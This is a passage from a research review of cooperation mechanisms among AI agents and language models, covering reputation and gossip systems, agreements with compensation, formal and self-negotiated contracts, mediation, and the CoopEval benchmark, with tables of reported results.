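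Stern judging, the best norm in theory, failed completely. One likely reason is that these agents must treat all their neighbours the same way. An agent with two good and two bad neighbours has to cooperate with all four or defect against all four, and under stern judging either move looks wrong to half of them.

The number of opponents affects cooperation even without a grid. When agents met random opponents, cooperation was 98 to 99 percent with one or four opponents a round and zero with eight. With more judges and more opponents, an agent's rating of any one neighbour probably has less influence on how that neighbour treats it.

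Results also depend heavily on the size of the fine. When a bad reputation could take away half of the payoff instead of 40 percent, cooperation was at least 92 percent in all four columns. When it could take away only 30 percent, cooperation was 15 percent or less. As with DRIVE, the fine exists only in the training signal, so a developer who cares about the game's own payoffs can train an agent to ignore its reputation. The fourth row shows the results when a tenth of the agents do so. When 30 percent of the agents did so, cooperation vanished.

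### Gossip among language models

Agents must agree on what a numbered label means, but a language model can already interpret "unreliable" as a criticism. *Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (Zhu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) uses this ability in a system called ALIGN, where agents play a donation game in which no pair meets twice. Only the recipient sees what the donor did, and it then posts a public message about the donor in one of five tones, from praise to criticism. Every agent is prompted to maximise its own long-term payoff.

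They prove that gossip can sustain cooperation in an endless game under the usual condition that the discount factor is at least c/b. Universal defection is also an equilibrium. The table shows the percentage of donors who cooperated in this version, averaged over five runs. Judging by the published scores, each agent acted as donor only four times per run.

| Model | Without gossip | With gossip |
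|---|---|---|
| **Chat models** | | |
| GPT-4o mini | 36 | 99 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, chat mode | 0 | 94 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0 | 94 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 8 | 60 |
| **Reasoning models** | | |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, reasoning mode | 0 | 100 |
| o4-mini | 0 | 98 |
| Kimi K2 | 0 | 73 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0 | 69 |

Zhu and colleagues argue that reasoning models are more sensitive to incentives than chat models, rather than inherently less cooperative, as Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues had suggested. When the game had a known last round, so that cooperation was not an equilibrium, the reasoning models mostly defected even with gossip, while some chat models kept cooperating. In the endless game with gossip, the two groups cooperated at similar average rates, 85 and 87 percent. Reasoning models were also more likely to criticise defectors, while chat models mostly made neutral comments about them.

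Agents gradually stopped helping a newcomer that always defected, so bad reports had consequences. Most models also did better than two colluding defectors that praised each other and slandered everyone else.

When Zhu and colleagues replaced the gossip messages with a 1 or a 0 without saying which was good, cooperation dropped sharply. Several models still cooperated less than they did with gossip even after being told what the numbers meant. Language therefore seems to help both by giving the labels a shared meaning and by conveying why an agent deserves its reputation.

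### Choosing partners by reputation

Agents in these experiments had to play whomever they met. If agents can choose whom to play, a good reputation also brings them more partners. In a simulation of image scoring, *Partner Choice Drives the Evolution of Cooperation via Indirect Reciprocity* (2015) found that cooperation rose from 52 to 96 percent when agents could choose partners instead of being assigned them at random.

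Ren, Fu and colleagues (2025) built partner choice into RepuNet, a system for language models described in *Reputation as a Solution to Cooperation Collapse in LLM-based MASs*. (This is not the Ren behind LR2.) Twenty agents running on GPT-4o mini start without connections, some described as prosocial and others as selfish. After each encounter, an agent writes a short assessment of its partner with a score from −1 to 1, updates its view of its own reputation, and decides whether to keep a link to the partner for future games. It may also gossip about an agent to others, who can then cut their links to that agent.

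The researchers tested the system in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Axelrod's payoffs, in a voluntary energy-saving programme, and in an investment game where a trustee can break a promise to share the proceeds. The table gives the percentage of cooperative outcomes in the last five rounds, averaged over five runs.

| | Prisoner's Dilemma | Energy saving | Investment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full RepuNet | 93 | 85 | 98 |
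| No gossip | 90 | 81 | 96 |
| Gossip but no reputations | 46 | 29 | 26 |
| Neither | 9 | 19 | 17 |

Cooperators with good reputations formed dense clusters and left defectors isolated. Gossip added only 2 to 4 points, perhaps because these agents could meet the same partner again and judge it directly. In Zhu and colleagues' game, where no two agents met twice, gossip was the only source of information. About 90 percent of the gossip in the energy-saving scenario was positive, so it did little to warn agents about defectors.

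The large difference between the first and last rows does not show how much cutting ties contributed. All four versions had a network of links, and none combined reputations with random partners. The reputation prompts also made agents reflect on how others saw them, which may have encouraged cooperation even if a bad reputation had no consequences.

Partner choice can also solve the problem with image scoring. In *Words are not Wind* (Krellner and Han, 2023), two players first decide whether to commit to cooperating, and the commitment counts only if both make it. Observers judge a player's move only if there was a commitment. A player can refuse to commit with someone it distrusts and defect without harming its own reputation, so it does not need a norm that weighs the partner's past. Krellner and Han find that this can prevent free riding in a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma without a third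 party to enforce the promise. Others will no longer commit to cooperating with a player who breaks one.

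## Agreements with a penalty for breach

In Krellner and Han's model, a player who breaks a promise loses future partners. Players can also agree on an immediate penalty for breach. Suppose two players are about to play a Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs 3, 2, 1 and 0. They agree that a player who defects on a cooperator will hand over k points, and an outside party enforces the agreement. The table shows one player's payoffs for k = 1.5.

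| | Other player cooperates | Other player defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 2 | 1.5 |
| **Defect** | 1.5 | 1 |

Against a cooperator, a player earns 2 by cooperating and 3 − k by defecting. Against a defector, it earns k by cooperating and 1 by defecting. Cooperation is therefore dominant if k > 1. The threshold is the same for a fine, but here the defector's penalty goes to the other player, so a one-sided defection still leaves the pair with 3 points in total. If both cooperate, no points change hands.

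Both players gain from such an agreement, because each earns 2 instead of 1. But someone has to draw it up, check the moves and collect any penalty. If this uses up m points, the pair still gains if m is below 2, the total the agreement adds. A player who supplies all m points gains only if m is below 1, and would still rather have the other player supply them.

### Who pays for the agreement

In *The Emergence of Commitments and Cooperation*, Han, Pereira and Santos (2012) asked whether players who give up some payoff to set up agreements can survive among players who don't. They modelled 100 players who meet at random, play once and tend to copy strategies with higher payoffs. Players don't recognise past partners and have no reputations. The paper uses payoffs of 2, 1, 0 and −1, so the figures below are 1 higher than the paper's to match the table.

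A proposer pays m to offer its partner an agreement. If the partner refuses, they don't play and each gets 1, the payoff for mutual defection. If the partner accepts and then defects, it pays the proposer k. With m = 0.05 and k = 4, the population consisted entirely of proposers 77 percent of the time and entirely of plain defectors 19 percent of the time.

*Good Agreements Make Good Friends* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2013) added free riders, who cooperate under an agreement but never pay for one. The paper also stopped charging proposers for offers that the partner refuses.

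| Strategy | If offered an agreement | Without an agreement | Its payoff against a proposer | The proposer's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proposer | accepts, cooperates | does not play | 2 − m/2 | 2 − m/2 |
| Cooperator | accepts, cooperates | cooperates | 2 | 2 − m |
| Defector | refuses | defects | 1 | 1 |
| Fake committer | accepts, defects | defects | 3 − k | k − m |
| Free rider | accepts, cooperates | defects | 2 | 2 − m |

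When two proposers meet, only one of them has to pay, so each pays half the time.

A free rider always scores higher than the proposer it meets, but two free riders defect against each other. In a large population split evenly between the two types, a proposer averages (4 − 1.5m)/2 points and a free rider 1.5, so proposers do better if m < 2/3. In the same comparison with fake committers, proposers do better if k > 1 + 3m/4. *A synergy of costly punishment and commitment in cooperation dilemmas* (Han and Lenaerts, 2016) states both conditions for the general donation game. Once k exceeds its threshold, raising it further makes little difference. If m is too high, free riders take over however large k is, and defectors then replace them.

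One remedy is for proposers to insist on splitting the arrangement cost, m, and to walk away from anyone who refuses. The limit on m then rises from 2/3 to 2, the pair's total gain from the agreement. Han and colleagues describe this as trading generosity for stability.

They also compared proposers with players who punish defectors without any prior agreement. When arranging an agreement and punishing a defector took equally few points from the player doing it, punishers had to take about 14 points from each defector to produce as much cooperation as the agreements did. This is partly because compensation of k points lowers the defector's payoff and raises the victim's by the same amount, which widens the gap between them by 2k. A punisher who gives up m points to take k from a defector widens the gap by only k − m. Agents in several of the punishment experiments attacked cooperators, but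 nobody can use compensation that way because only players who accepted an agreement ever owe it.

Punishers do have one advantage, because they can penalize free riders for defecting when there is no agreement. Han and Lenaerts therefore tested players who propose agreements some of the time and punish defectors otherwise. Over a wide range of mixtures, these players produced more cooperation than either pure strategy, especially when arranging agreements sharply reduced payoffs.

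Outside a simulation, high compensation would give a proposer a reason to provoke or invent breaches, a side effect that these models leave out. At k = 4 and m = 0.05, a proposer earns 3.95 from a partner that breaks the agreement and less than 2 from one that keeps it. Setting k between its threshold and 2 avoids this incentive.

Two later studies partly revise the earlier findings. According to *When agreement-accepting free-riders are a necessary evil for the evolution of cooperation*, proposers who don't know in advance who will accept may need the help of free riders to isolate defectors. *Apology and forgiveness evolve to resolve failures in cooperative agreements* considers repeated games, where one agreement can cover many rounds, so a high arrangement cost does less harm. The most successful players in these games keep an agreement unless they make a mistake, and defect for the rest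 of the match if their partner breaks it.

### A public promise without a fine

All of this assumes that players who break an agreement pay compensation. Krellner and Han point out that these players will be reluctant to pay, so a powerful institution may be needed to enforce it. Such institutions are fairly recent, and even a modern state does not intervene when someone breaks a promise to meet for coffee. In Krellner and Han's own model, the only penalty is a bad reputation.

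Each of the nine strategies combines one of three rules for committing (always, never, or only with partners the player trusts) with one of three rules for cooperating (always, never, or only under a commitment). Every player has its own opinion of every other player, and observers sometimes misread a move.

Suppose observers misread 5 percent of moves. In a large population, about 95 percent of players will then trust someone who keeps commitments, and 5 percent will trust someone who always breaks them. Suppose also that cooperating gives the partner b = 2 points and takes c = 1 from the cooperator, and that making a commitment takes 0.1 from each player. Two reliable players trust each other in about 90 percent of their meetings and each gain 0.9 points when they do, compared with mutual defection, so they average 0.81 per meeting. A player who always commits and then defects gains 1.9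 points from a trusting partner but finds one in only 5 percent of meetings, for an average of 0.095. In the simulations, the strategy of committing only with trusted partners and cooperating only under a commitment became very common, and cooperation was high.

Private opinions often undermine reputation systems, because observers who disagree about a partner also disagree about whether a refusal to help it was fair. The public commitment removes this problem, since observers only need to know whether a commitment was made. But the model assumes that everyone knows this without error, so agents that make their deals in private would need a trustworthy public record of them.

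### Contracts between learning agents

The players in these models copy ready-made strategies. Christoffersen, Haupt and Hadfield-Menell (2022), in *Formal Contracts Mitigate Social Dilemmas in Multi-Agent RL*, instead let reinforcement learners choose a contract and learn how to behave under it. They start from a Markov game, in which agents act step by step in a shared environment whose state depends on their actions, and add a stage at the beginning:

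1. One agent proposes a contract, which is a rule for moving reward between agents depending on the state and their actions.
2. The other agents accept or reject it.
3. If all of them accept, they play the game with the transfers in force. Otherwise they play the original game.

They prove that in every subgame perfect equilibrium of this extended game, the agents maximise their total reward. The proof requires that the agents can observe the full state, the range of possible contracts is rich enough, and the transfers are binding.

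A contract can penalise any departure from the best joint behaviour so heavily that no agent departs from it. The proposer can also demand side payments that leave the other agents only just willing to accept. It then keeps everything the contract adds to the total payoff, so it wants that total to be as large as possible.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the proposer could offer a contract under which a lone defector pays 3 points and the responder pays the proposer 1 point if both cooperate. Cooperation is then the dominant strategy for both agents. The responder ends up with 1 point, the same as if it had refused, and the proposer gets 3. The outcome is efficient but very unequal, and which agent gets more depends only on who may propose.

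Christoffersen and colleagues tested contracts in single-move games, including the Prisoner's Dilemma, and in simulations of traffic, pollution and a shared resource. They report that standard learning algorithms found socially optimal behaviour once contracts were available.

Learning to use contracts is harder than the theorem might suggest. An agent can't tell whether a contract is good until the others have learned to act sensibly under it, and they won't learn this if they keep rejecting it. *Formal contracts mitigate social dilemmas in multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Haupt, Christoffersen and colleagues, 2024) reduces the problem with a training method based on multi-objective reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns to act well under many different reward functions. The paper also proves that a richer range of contracts leads to higher welfare, even when agents see only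 part of the state. A designer who limits the range therefore gives up some potential welfare to make good contracts easier to find.

### When both players make offers

Letting one agent propose an agreement and requiring the others' consent is important. In *Endogenous Games and Mechanisms*, Jackson and Wilkie (2000) studied what happens when both players make binding promises of payment at the same time, without needing each other's consent. They assume full information and no cost of contracting, conditions under which many economists expected players to reach an efficient outcome by bargaining.

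Their example is a Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs of 4, 2, 0 and −1. If each player promises to pay the other 2 points for cooperating, neither can gain by defecting, so mutual cooperation becomes an equilibrium. But the promises themselves are not an equilibrium. Suppose the second player has made its promise, and the first player instead offers to pay the second 1.1 points for each player who cooperates, including the first player. The table gives the first player's payoff and then the second's.

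| | Second cooperates | Second defects |
|---|---|---|
| **First cooperates** | 1.8, 2.2 | −0.1, 3.1 |
| **First defects** | 2.9, 0.1 | 0, 0 |

The first player promises to pay the second if the first player itself cooperates, which cancels more than half of the reward the second had offered it for cooperating. The first player now does better by defecting whatever the second does, and the second's best reply is to cooperate. The first player gets 2.9 points instead of 2, while the pair's total falls from 4 to 3.

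Jackson and Wilkie prove that, with two players, an outcome is possible in equilibrium only if each player gets at least its "solo payoff", the amount it could secure if it alone could make promises. In this game the solo payoff is 3, because a player can promise the other just over 1 point to cooperate, then defect and earn 4. No outcome gives both players 3, so every equilibrium is inefficient.

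Some Prisoner's Dilemmas don't have this problem. A player who defects while paying the other to cooperate earns T − (P − S), which is more than R only if T − R is larger than P − S. With payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0, the two differences are equal, so this player earns 2, the same as from mutual cooperation. If each player promises to pay 1 point for defecting alone, neither can gain by changing its promise.

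Where one-sided promises fail, Jackson and Wilkie expect institutions to emerge, such as limits on which contracts players may write or third parties whose rulings bind both sides. One such limit is the rule that one agent proposes a contract and everyone must accept it for it to take effect.

### Language models that write their own contracts

In most earlier experiments with contracts, agents bargained only over a number in a contract of fixed form. In *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts*, Wyse, Bustos and colleagues (2026) let language models negotiate the terms in conversation.

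Two players, Red and Blue, cross a four-by-four board and pay a chip of the matching colour for each square they enter. Each starts with 14 chips of its own colour, none of the other player's and two green ones for the start and goal squares. A player that reaches the goal gets 20 points plus 5 for every chip it has left, and otherwise it gets nothing. The players can promise to pay for some of each other's later moves, but they are free to refuse when the time comes.

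There are 80 boards. On 20 of them, both players can finish alone, and on another 20 each needs exactly two chips from the other. On the remaining 40, Red can finish alone but Blue needs help. Six models each played every board against a copy of themselves, without a contract and with each of three kinds:

- **Code.** The players agree which squares each will pay for, a judge model converts this into a machine-readable list, and both confirm it. The software then makes the payments automatically. A player that has run out of chips for a payment immediately scores 0.
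- **Natural language.** The negotiation itself serves as the contract. The judge rereads it each turn and decides whether it covers the proposed move.
- **Points.** Each player can promise the other up to 20 of its own points if it reaches the goal, which gives the other a reason to help.

The table gives joint rewards as a percentage of the maximum. The first column shows how often players broke their non-binding promises when there was no contract.

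| Model | Promises broken (%) | No contract | Code | Natural language | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 23 | 72 | 88 | 76 | 73 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1 | 91 | 93 | 79 | 89 |
| Llama Maverick | 13 | 97 | 96 | 77 | 99 |
| Llama Scout | 53 | 84 | 83 | 80 | 85 |
| Qwen3 235B | 39 | 66 | 90 | 81 | 69 |
| Qwen3 30B | 94 | 52 | 82 | 60 | 53 |
| **Average** | 32 | 77 | 89 | 75 | 78 |

Code contracts helped most: both players reached the goal in 79 percent of games, compared with 60 percent without a contract. But nearly all the improvement came from GPT-4.1 and the two Qwen models, which had done worst without contracts. The results for the other three changed by 2 points or less.

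Contracts did not make the models more trustworthy. The models broke an average of 29 percent of their promises with code contracts, 33 percent with natural-language contracts and 30 percent with points. These rates count only the non-binding promises that players still made alongside the contract, and players made 38 percent fewer of these with code contracts. Qwen3 30B still broke 94 percent of its promises, but its joint reward rose from 52 to 82 percent because it had less need to rely on promises.

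Wyse and colleagues also ran a version in which players swap chips immediately, so neither has to trust the other to hand over chips later. In that version, code contracts raised the average joint reward only from 81 to 84 percent. This suggests that the contracts help mainly by ensuring that players hand over the chips they promised. They could also help by making the players plan their routes together before the first move. The experiment did not include a written plan that nobody enforces, which would have separated the two effects.

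Natural-language contracts did the most harm on boards where each player needed two chips from the other. Both players finished in 46 percent of these games, compared with 61 percent without a contract and 79 percent with a code contract. Both kinds of contract covered about 1.3 squares per player on average, so players usually still needed another deal. They made half as many further deals under natural-language contracts as under code contracts. When they declined a deal, they cited the existing contract 94 percent of the time, compared with 74 percent under code contracts. Perhaps the list of squares in a code contract makes it easier to see what is missing.

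On the boards where only Blue needed help, code contracts raised Blue's average reward by 68 percent and left Red's about the same. Red always opened the negotiation and could have finished alone, so a purely selfish Red should have demanded something in return for its help. Points contracts let it do this directly, and on 39 percent of these boards only one player received any points from the other. Even so, the share of these boards on which both players did better than they would have alone was only 10 percent with points contracts, 9 percent with natural language contracts, 6 percent with code contracts and zero without a contract. Wyse and colleagues suspect that the models fail to identify the better routes a contract could make possible, and settle for an even split instead.

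The terms also depended on what GPT-4.1 could see. On these boards, Red negotiated a net gain of 12.9 points when the model could see the other player's position, chips and best route, and 5.1 points when it couldn't.

### Gaps in the terms and reliance on the enforcer

Economists call a contract incomplete if it doesn't cover every situation. The players who needed two chips and secured 1.3 had incomplete contracts, though they could have filled the gap with another deal. Gaps do more damage when a player can profit from them.

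In Song and Han's (2025) *Emergence of Cooperation and Commitment in Optional Prisoner's Dilemma*, players who have committed may cooperate, defect or leave the game, and leaving earns more than mutual defection but less than mutual cooperation. With no reward for keeping a commitment, the option to leave made players slightly more willing to commit, but hardly any of them cooperated afterwards. Song and Han then added an institution that rewards compliance. A moderate reward was enough for cooperation to spread if only players who committed and cooperated received it. When the institution also rewarded players who committed and then left, some players did so and collected the reward. This looser rule still produced higher total payoffs than the stricter one in some cases where leaving was valuable and the budget for rewards was small.

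Players may also agree to drop a penalty after a breach. If the penalty would destroy points, both can gain by replacing it with a smaller payment, and a player who expects this has less reason to keep the agreement. The economists Baliga and Sjöström note that fines paid to a third party avoid this problem, because a fine transfers money rather than destroying it. Compensation to the victim has the same advantage, since the victim would lose whatever the defector saved by cancelling it. However, a third party that keeps the fines profits from declaring a breach even when none occurred.

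Occasional failures to collect compensation matter less if the compensation is high. Han and colleagues show that if a victim receives the compensation k with probability p, pk replaces k in the conditions. At m = 0.05, compensation of 4 points would still deter fake committers if the enforcer collected it in only 26 percent of cases. But at 4 points, a player also earns more from a broken agreement than from an honest partner, so an enforcer that misses many breaches has to be very good at rejecting false claims.

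The judge in Wyse and colleagues' experiment was Qwen3 235B, which was also one of the six players. Of the 1,155 moves it approved under natural-language contracts, it got three wrong, each time by confusing a square with one nearby. This record is impressive, but the board was small and the terms were simple. Wyse and colleagues leave agents with explicitly misaligned goals to future work, so the error rate is weak evidence of how the judge would handle players that were trying to deceive it.

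## One test of repetition, reputation, mediation and contracts

Most of the studies so far tested one device, each with its own models, games and payoffs, so their results can't show whether contracts work better than repetition or reputation. Tewolde and colleagues built the benchmark CoopEval to make that comparison. They tested the same six language models with repetition, reputation, contracts and mediation, in which players may hand over their move to a third party that follows a rule everyone knows in advance.

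### The games and the devices

The models were Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B, and Gemini 3 Flash (with and without reasoning). The prompts told each model to maximise its own points and gave the moves neutral labels such as A0 and A1. Each model replied with a probability for each move, and the software drew a move using those probabilities.

| Game | Players | Each earns if all cooperate | Each earns if all defect | Most a lone defector can earn |
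|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 2 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Public goods game | 3 | 1.5 | 1 | 2 |
| Traveler's Dilemma | 2 | 5 | 2 | 6 |
| Trust game | 2 | 10 | 4 | 20 |

In the Traveler's Dilemma, each player names a number from 2 to 5. If the numbers match, both players earn that number. If they differ, the player who named the lower number earns that number plus 2, and the other earns it minus 2. Each player therefore gains by naming one less than the other, until both name 2. In the trust game, one player decides whether to invest while the other decides whether to share the returns. Only the second player gains by defecting on a cooperator.

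The devices worked as follows:

- **Repetition.** The same players meet again with probability 0.8 after each round, and see what everyone did in the last three rounds.
- **Reputation.** Players get new partners every round. In the simple version, they see their partner's last three rounds. In the extended version, they also see what that partner's earlier partners had done before, and so on back. (The paper calls these Reputation− and Reputation+.)
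- **Mediation.** Each player proposes a mediator by stating which move it will make for a given number of delegating players. The players then vote, approving as many proposals as they like, and chance breaks ties. Under the winning mediator, they can delegate or choose a move themselves.
- **Contracts.** Each player proposes a payment to or from the other players for each possible move. The players vote in the same way, and the winning contract applies only if everyone signs it.

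For repetition and reputation, the researchers always ran 15 rounds and weighted each round at 0.8 times the one before, so the first round makes up about a fifth of the score. They ran every possible match-up of models three times, for more than 50,000 decisions in total. Under reputation, partners changed within a run.

### Why every device can work in theory

Tewolde and colleagues prove one theorem for all these devices. It covers any game in which players move once and simultaneously, and in which some combination of moves gives every player a higher payoff than a Nash equilibrium of the game. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, mutual cooperation gives both players more than the equilibrium, mutual defection. Under mediation or contracts, there is a subgame perfect equilibrium in which the players get these higher payoffs. The same is true of repetition and extended reputation if the continuation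 probability is high enough.

The proof adapts grim trigger to each device. Players make the moves in *a* as long as everyone keeps to the plan, and otherwise play *s*\*.

Under repetition, this is grim trigger. Under extended reputation, every agent starts with the label "good" and permanently becomes "bad" if it departs from *a* when its partners are good. Agents play *a* with good partners and *s*\* with bad ones. Punishing a bad partner doesn't change an agent's own label, so the threat is credible.

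Under mediation, everyone proposes and approves a mediator that plays a if all players delegate. If only some do, it plays their moves in s\*. A player who stays out then gets no more than its payoff in s\*, so everyone delegates. Under contracts, a player who makes its move in a collects M points from every other player, where M is larger than any possible gain from making a different move. Playing a becomes the dominant move, and the transfers cancel out when everyone does so. If some other mediator or contract wins the vote, the players ignore or reject it and play s\*, so nobody gains by proposing one.

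Simple reputation has a weaker guarantee. It supports cooperation in a Nash equilibrium, but the paper's strategy relies on a threat that may not be credible, because partners can't tell whether an agent defected to punish someone. Repetition and extended reputation also have only this weaker guarantee when players see a limited number of past rounds, as they did in the experiment. Seeing three rounds is still enough to deter defection in the Prisoner's Dilemma. A defector gains 1 point but loses 0.8 + 0.64 + 0.51 = 1.95, even if the punishment lasts only while the defection is visible.

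Mutual defection remains an equilibrium under every device, so the theorem doesn't predict how often real players will cooperate or which device will do best.

### A mediator in the Prisoner's Dilemma

Suppose the mediator cooperates for both players if both delegate, and defects for a player who delegates alone. The table gives one player's payoff.

| | Other cooperates | Other defects | Other delegates |
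|---|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| **Defect** | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| **Delegate** | 3 | 1 | 2 |

Delegating always earns more than cooperating. It earns as much as defecting if the other player chooses its own move, and more if the other player delegates. A player can therefore delegate without trusting its partner, and if both delegate, each earns 2.

The mediator makes the conditional commitment that two players in a one-shot game cannot make on their own, so it must not cooperate on behalf of one player if the other has not also delegated to it. It does not fine players or transfer points.

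Delegating was a Nash equilibrium under 80 to 89 percent of the mediators the models proposed for the Prisoner's Dilemma and the trust game, but the rate was about 22 percent lower in the other two games. Cooperation was at least as good as defection, whatever the others did, under 81 percent of the contracts they proposed for the Prisoner's Dilemma and 94 percent of those for the public goods game. In most settings, at least one proposal received unanimous approval 70 to 90 percent of the time, so a group didn't need every member to be a good designer.

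### What the models did

To compare games with different payoffs, Tewolde and colleagues converted the payoffs to a score, where 0 is what players earn if everyone defects and 1 is what they earn if everyone cooperates. In the Prisoner's Dilemma and the public goods game, this score equals the share of cooperative moves. The averages below come from the paper, and the scores for single games are calculated from its payoff tables.

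| Device | Prisoner's Dilemma | Public goods | Traveler's Dilemma | Trust | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.07 |
| Repetition | 0.77 | 0.33 | 0.36 | 0.89 | 0.59 |
| Simple reputation | 0.41 | 0.17 | 0.04 | 0.67 | 0.32 |
| Extended reputation | 0.36 | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.43 | 0.23 |
| Mediation | 0.83 | 0.47 | 0.67 | 0.81 | 0.70 |
| Contracts | 0.84 | 0.88 | 0.71 | 0.78 | 0.80 |

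Without a device, every model except GPT-4o defected almost all the time. Two of these models, Qwen and one version of Gemini, do not use extended reasoning, so reasoning alone can't explain the defection. GPT-4o cooperated about half the time in three of the games and about 20 percent of the time in the public goods game.

Contracts had the best average, but repetition did best in the trust game and came close to mediation and contracts in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Repetition fell far behind in the other two games, where GPT-5.2, GPT-4o and Qwen often defected in the first round.

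Mediation did much worse with three players than with two. One likely reason is that the mediator cooperates only if every player delegates. If each player delegates 80 percent of the time, two players both delegate in 64 percent of games, but three all delegate in only 51 percent. GPT-4o and Qwen often failed to delegate. In some of its explanations, GPT-4o described delegating as the dominant move but then picked at random to "stay unpredictable".

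The researchers also had GPT-5.2 sort the models' stated reasons into 15 types. The most common reasons under every device included maximising the model's own payoff and playing an equilibrium strategy. Concern for the group's total payoff was rare. These reasons match the instruction to maximise points, so they are weak evidence of what the models would do without that instruction.

### Selection for higher payoffs

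Users will probably drop agents that earn little and copy those that earn more. Tewolde and colleagues modelled this with replicator dynamics, a standard model of evolution in which a type's share of the population grows if it earns more than average. If xᵢ is the share of model i and fᵢ is its average payoff against the current population, each step changes the share to

xᵢ e^(0.1 fᵢ) / Σⱼ xⱼ e^(0.1 fⱼ).

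The sum in the denominator covers all the models, so the new shares add up to 1. The population started with equal shares and went through 1,000 steps, and the models themselves never changed.

A Prisoner's Dilemma with two simple types shows why a device can reverse the direction of selection. Without a device, an unconditional cooperator always earns 1 point less than a defector, so the ratio of cooperators to defectors falls by about 10 percent per step. Suppose instead that the mediator above is available, and that a share x of the population always delegates while the rest always defect. A delegator earns 2 from other delegators and 1 from defectors, or 1 + x on average, while a defector always earns 1. Delegators therefore spread from any starting share above zero. Tit-for-tat needs a starting share above a quarter to spread when the continuation probability is 0.8.

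Selection raised the average score from 0.59 to 0.99 under repetition, from 0.70 to 1.00 under mediation and from 0.80 to 1.00 under contracts. Without a device, GPT-4o's cooperation put it at a disadvantage, and the average score fell from 0.07 to 0.02. The models whose share shrank under the devices were often those that had defected or picked at random, and as they disappeared, the remaining models cooperated more. In one run of the public goods game with contracts, Qwen was the second-best performer in the original mix of models but the second-worst in the final one, probably because fewer generous partners were left to exploit.

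This is good evidence that a careless or exploitative model does not always win under these devices. It is weaker evidence about what would happen if developers trained agents to earn more, because selection was limited to six existing models, none of which had practised finding loopholes in a contract.

The researchers could not calculate this measure for reputation. Replicator dynamics uses each model's earnings against each of the others to recompute the averages as the models' shares change. Under reputation, what a model earns from a partner also depends on what both did with everyone else, so every new mix of models would need a new experiment. Reputation can therefore be compared with the other devices only on the scores from before selection.

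### Why reputation did worst

Under the reputation mechanism, agents often defected in the first round, before anyone had a record. In the public goods game and the Traveler's Dilemma, every model except the two versions of Gemini defected in that round between 50 and 100 percent of the time. These early defections lowered the score directly, since the first round has the largest weight, and gave most agents a bad record.

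A good record then brought little reward. Suppose an agent in the Prisoner's Dilemma has a next partner who looks only at its last move. Cooperating loses the agent 1 point now, and the partner's cooperation in the next round is worth 2 points. The next round happens with probability 0.8, so cooperating is worthwhile only if it raises the partner's chance of cooperating by more than 1/(2 × 0.8), or 62.5 percentage points. The models did punish, defecting 80 to 100 percent of the time against partners that had defected in the previous round. But they cooperated less with partners that had just cooperated than with partners that had no record. They sometimes gave reciprocity as a reason under repetition but almost never under reputation, where 58 percent of explanations instead mentioned uncertainty about the other players.

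The extended version gave agents the information they need, in theory, to tell a punisher from a defector, but it scored lower than the simple version. Tewolde and colleagues conclude that the extra information, or the way they presented it, does more harm than good. The prompts listed this information as nested histories, so an agent had to trace who had played whom and when.

However, most of this difference comes from the trust game. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, extended reputation did better than simple reputation in two of the five settings tested, which varied the continuation probability and the number of visible rounds. Showing agents two past rounds instead of three raised cooperation from 41 to 49 percent under simple reputation and from 36 to 54 percent under extended reputation, but showing four instead of three did not lower it further.

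Stronger evidence that long histories can do harm comes from games with a fixed partner. In *The Memory Curse*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) had seven open-weight models play four social dilemmas for up to 500 rounds, with up to 80 past rounds visible. Cooperation declined with longer histories in 18 of the 28 combinations of model and game. In the trust game, the researchers then replaced 78 of the 80 visible rounds with invented mutual cooperation, and cooperation largely recovered. The prompt stayed the same length, so the record of past defections must have caused much of the decline. If that also happens under reputation, extended histories may do harm because they show more defections. But five of the seven models cooperated almost perfectly in the Prisoner's Dilemma however many past rounds they saw.

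Simple reputation also worked worse when the future mattered more, the opposite of what theory predicts. As the continuation probability rose from 0.7 to 0.9, cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma fell from 54 to 32 percent. In Zhu and colleagues' gossip experiments, cooperation generally rose with the discount factor, especially among reasoning models. Their agents also read explicit judgements of each other, whereas Tewolde and colleagues' agents had only raw histories and no shared norm for interpreting them. The low scores are therefore probably due to this version of reputation, not reputation in general. Tewolde gives the same explanation in *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure* and says that the benchmark compares specific implementations, not whole families of devices.

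### How firm the ranking is

The gap between reputation and the other devices is large, but the order of the top three is less certain because, with only three runs per combination, chance visibly affects the scores. Repetition scored 0.77 in the Prisoner's Dilemma under the main settings, but between 0.84 and 0.86 in the four variants with a different history length or continuation probability, which is as good as mediation and contracts.

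The ranking also depends on the type of game. In a stag hunt run as a check, where mutual cooperation is an equilibrium even without a device, simple reputation did best, averaging 4.96 out of 5 points, and contracts did worst of the devices, averaging 4.33. GPT-4o and Qwen had particular trouble with the contracts. *Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies* (Ng and Shen, 2026) used the same method of proposing and voting on mediators in a simulated marketplace, where mediation did better than contracts.

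Mediation and contracts also had the advantage that players proposed terms and voted on them before the game. Players under repetition and reputation had no chance to agree on a strategy or a norm, so some of the gap may come from the vote. A fairer comparison would let players under reputation vote on a rule for judging each other.

The contracts were also free, and the software enforced them perfectly. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, they earned each player only 0.07 points per game more than repetition did, so an arrangement fee of 0.08 points per player would have eliminated the advantage. Players also didn't need to have the points they agreed to pay. One contract in the paper's sample prompts pays 18 points for a single move, and a real agent might not have that much. Mediation similarly assumes a third party that always follows its published rule and charges no fee.

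All the games were small, with two to four moves per player and payoffs that everyone knew. In a more complex setting, a mediator would need rules for far more situations.

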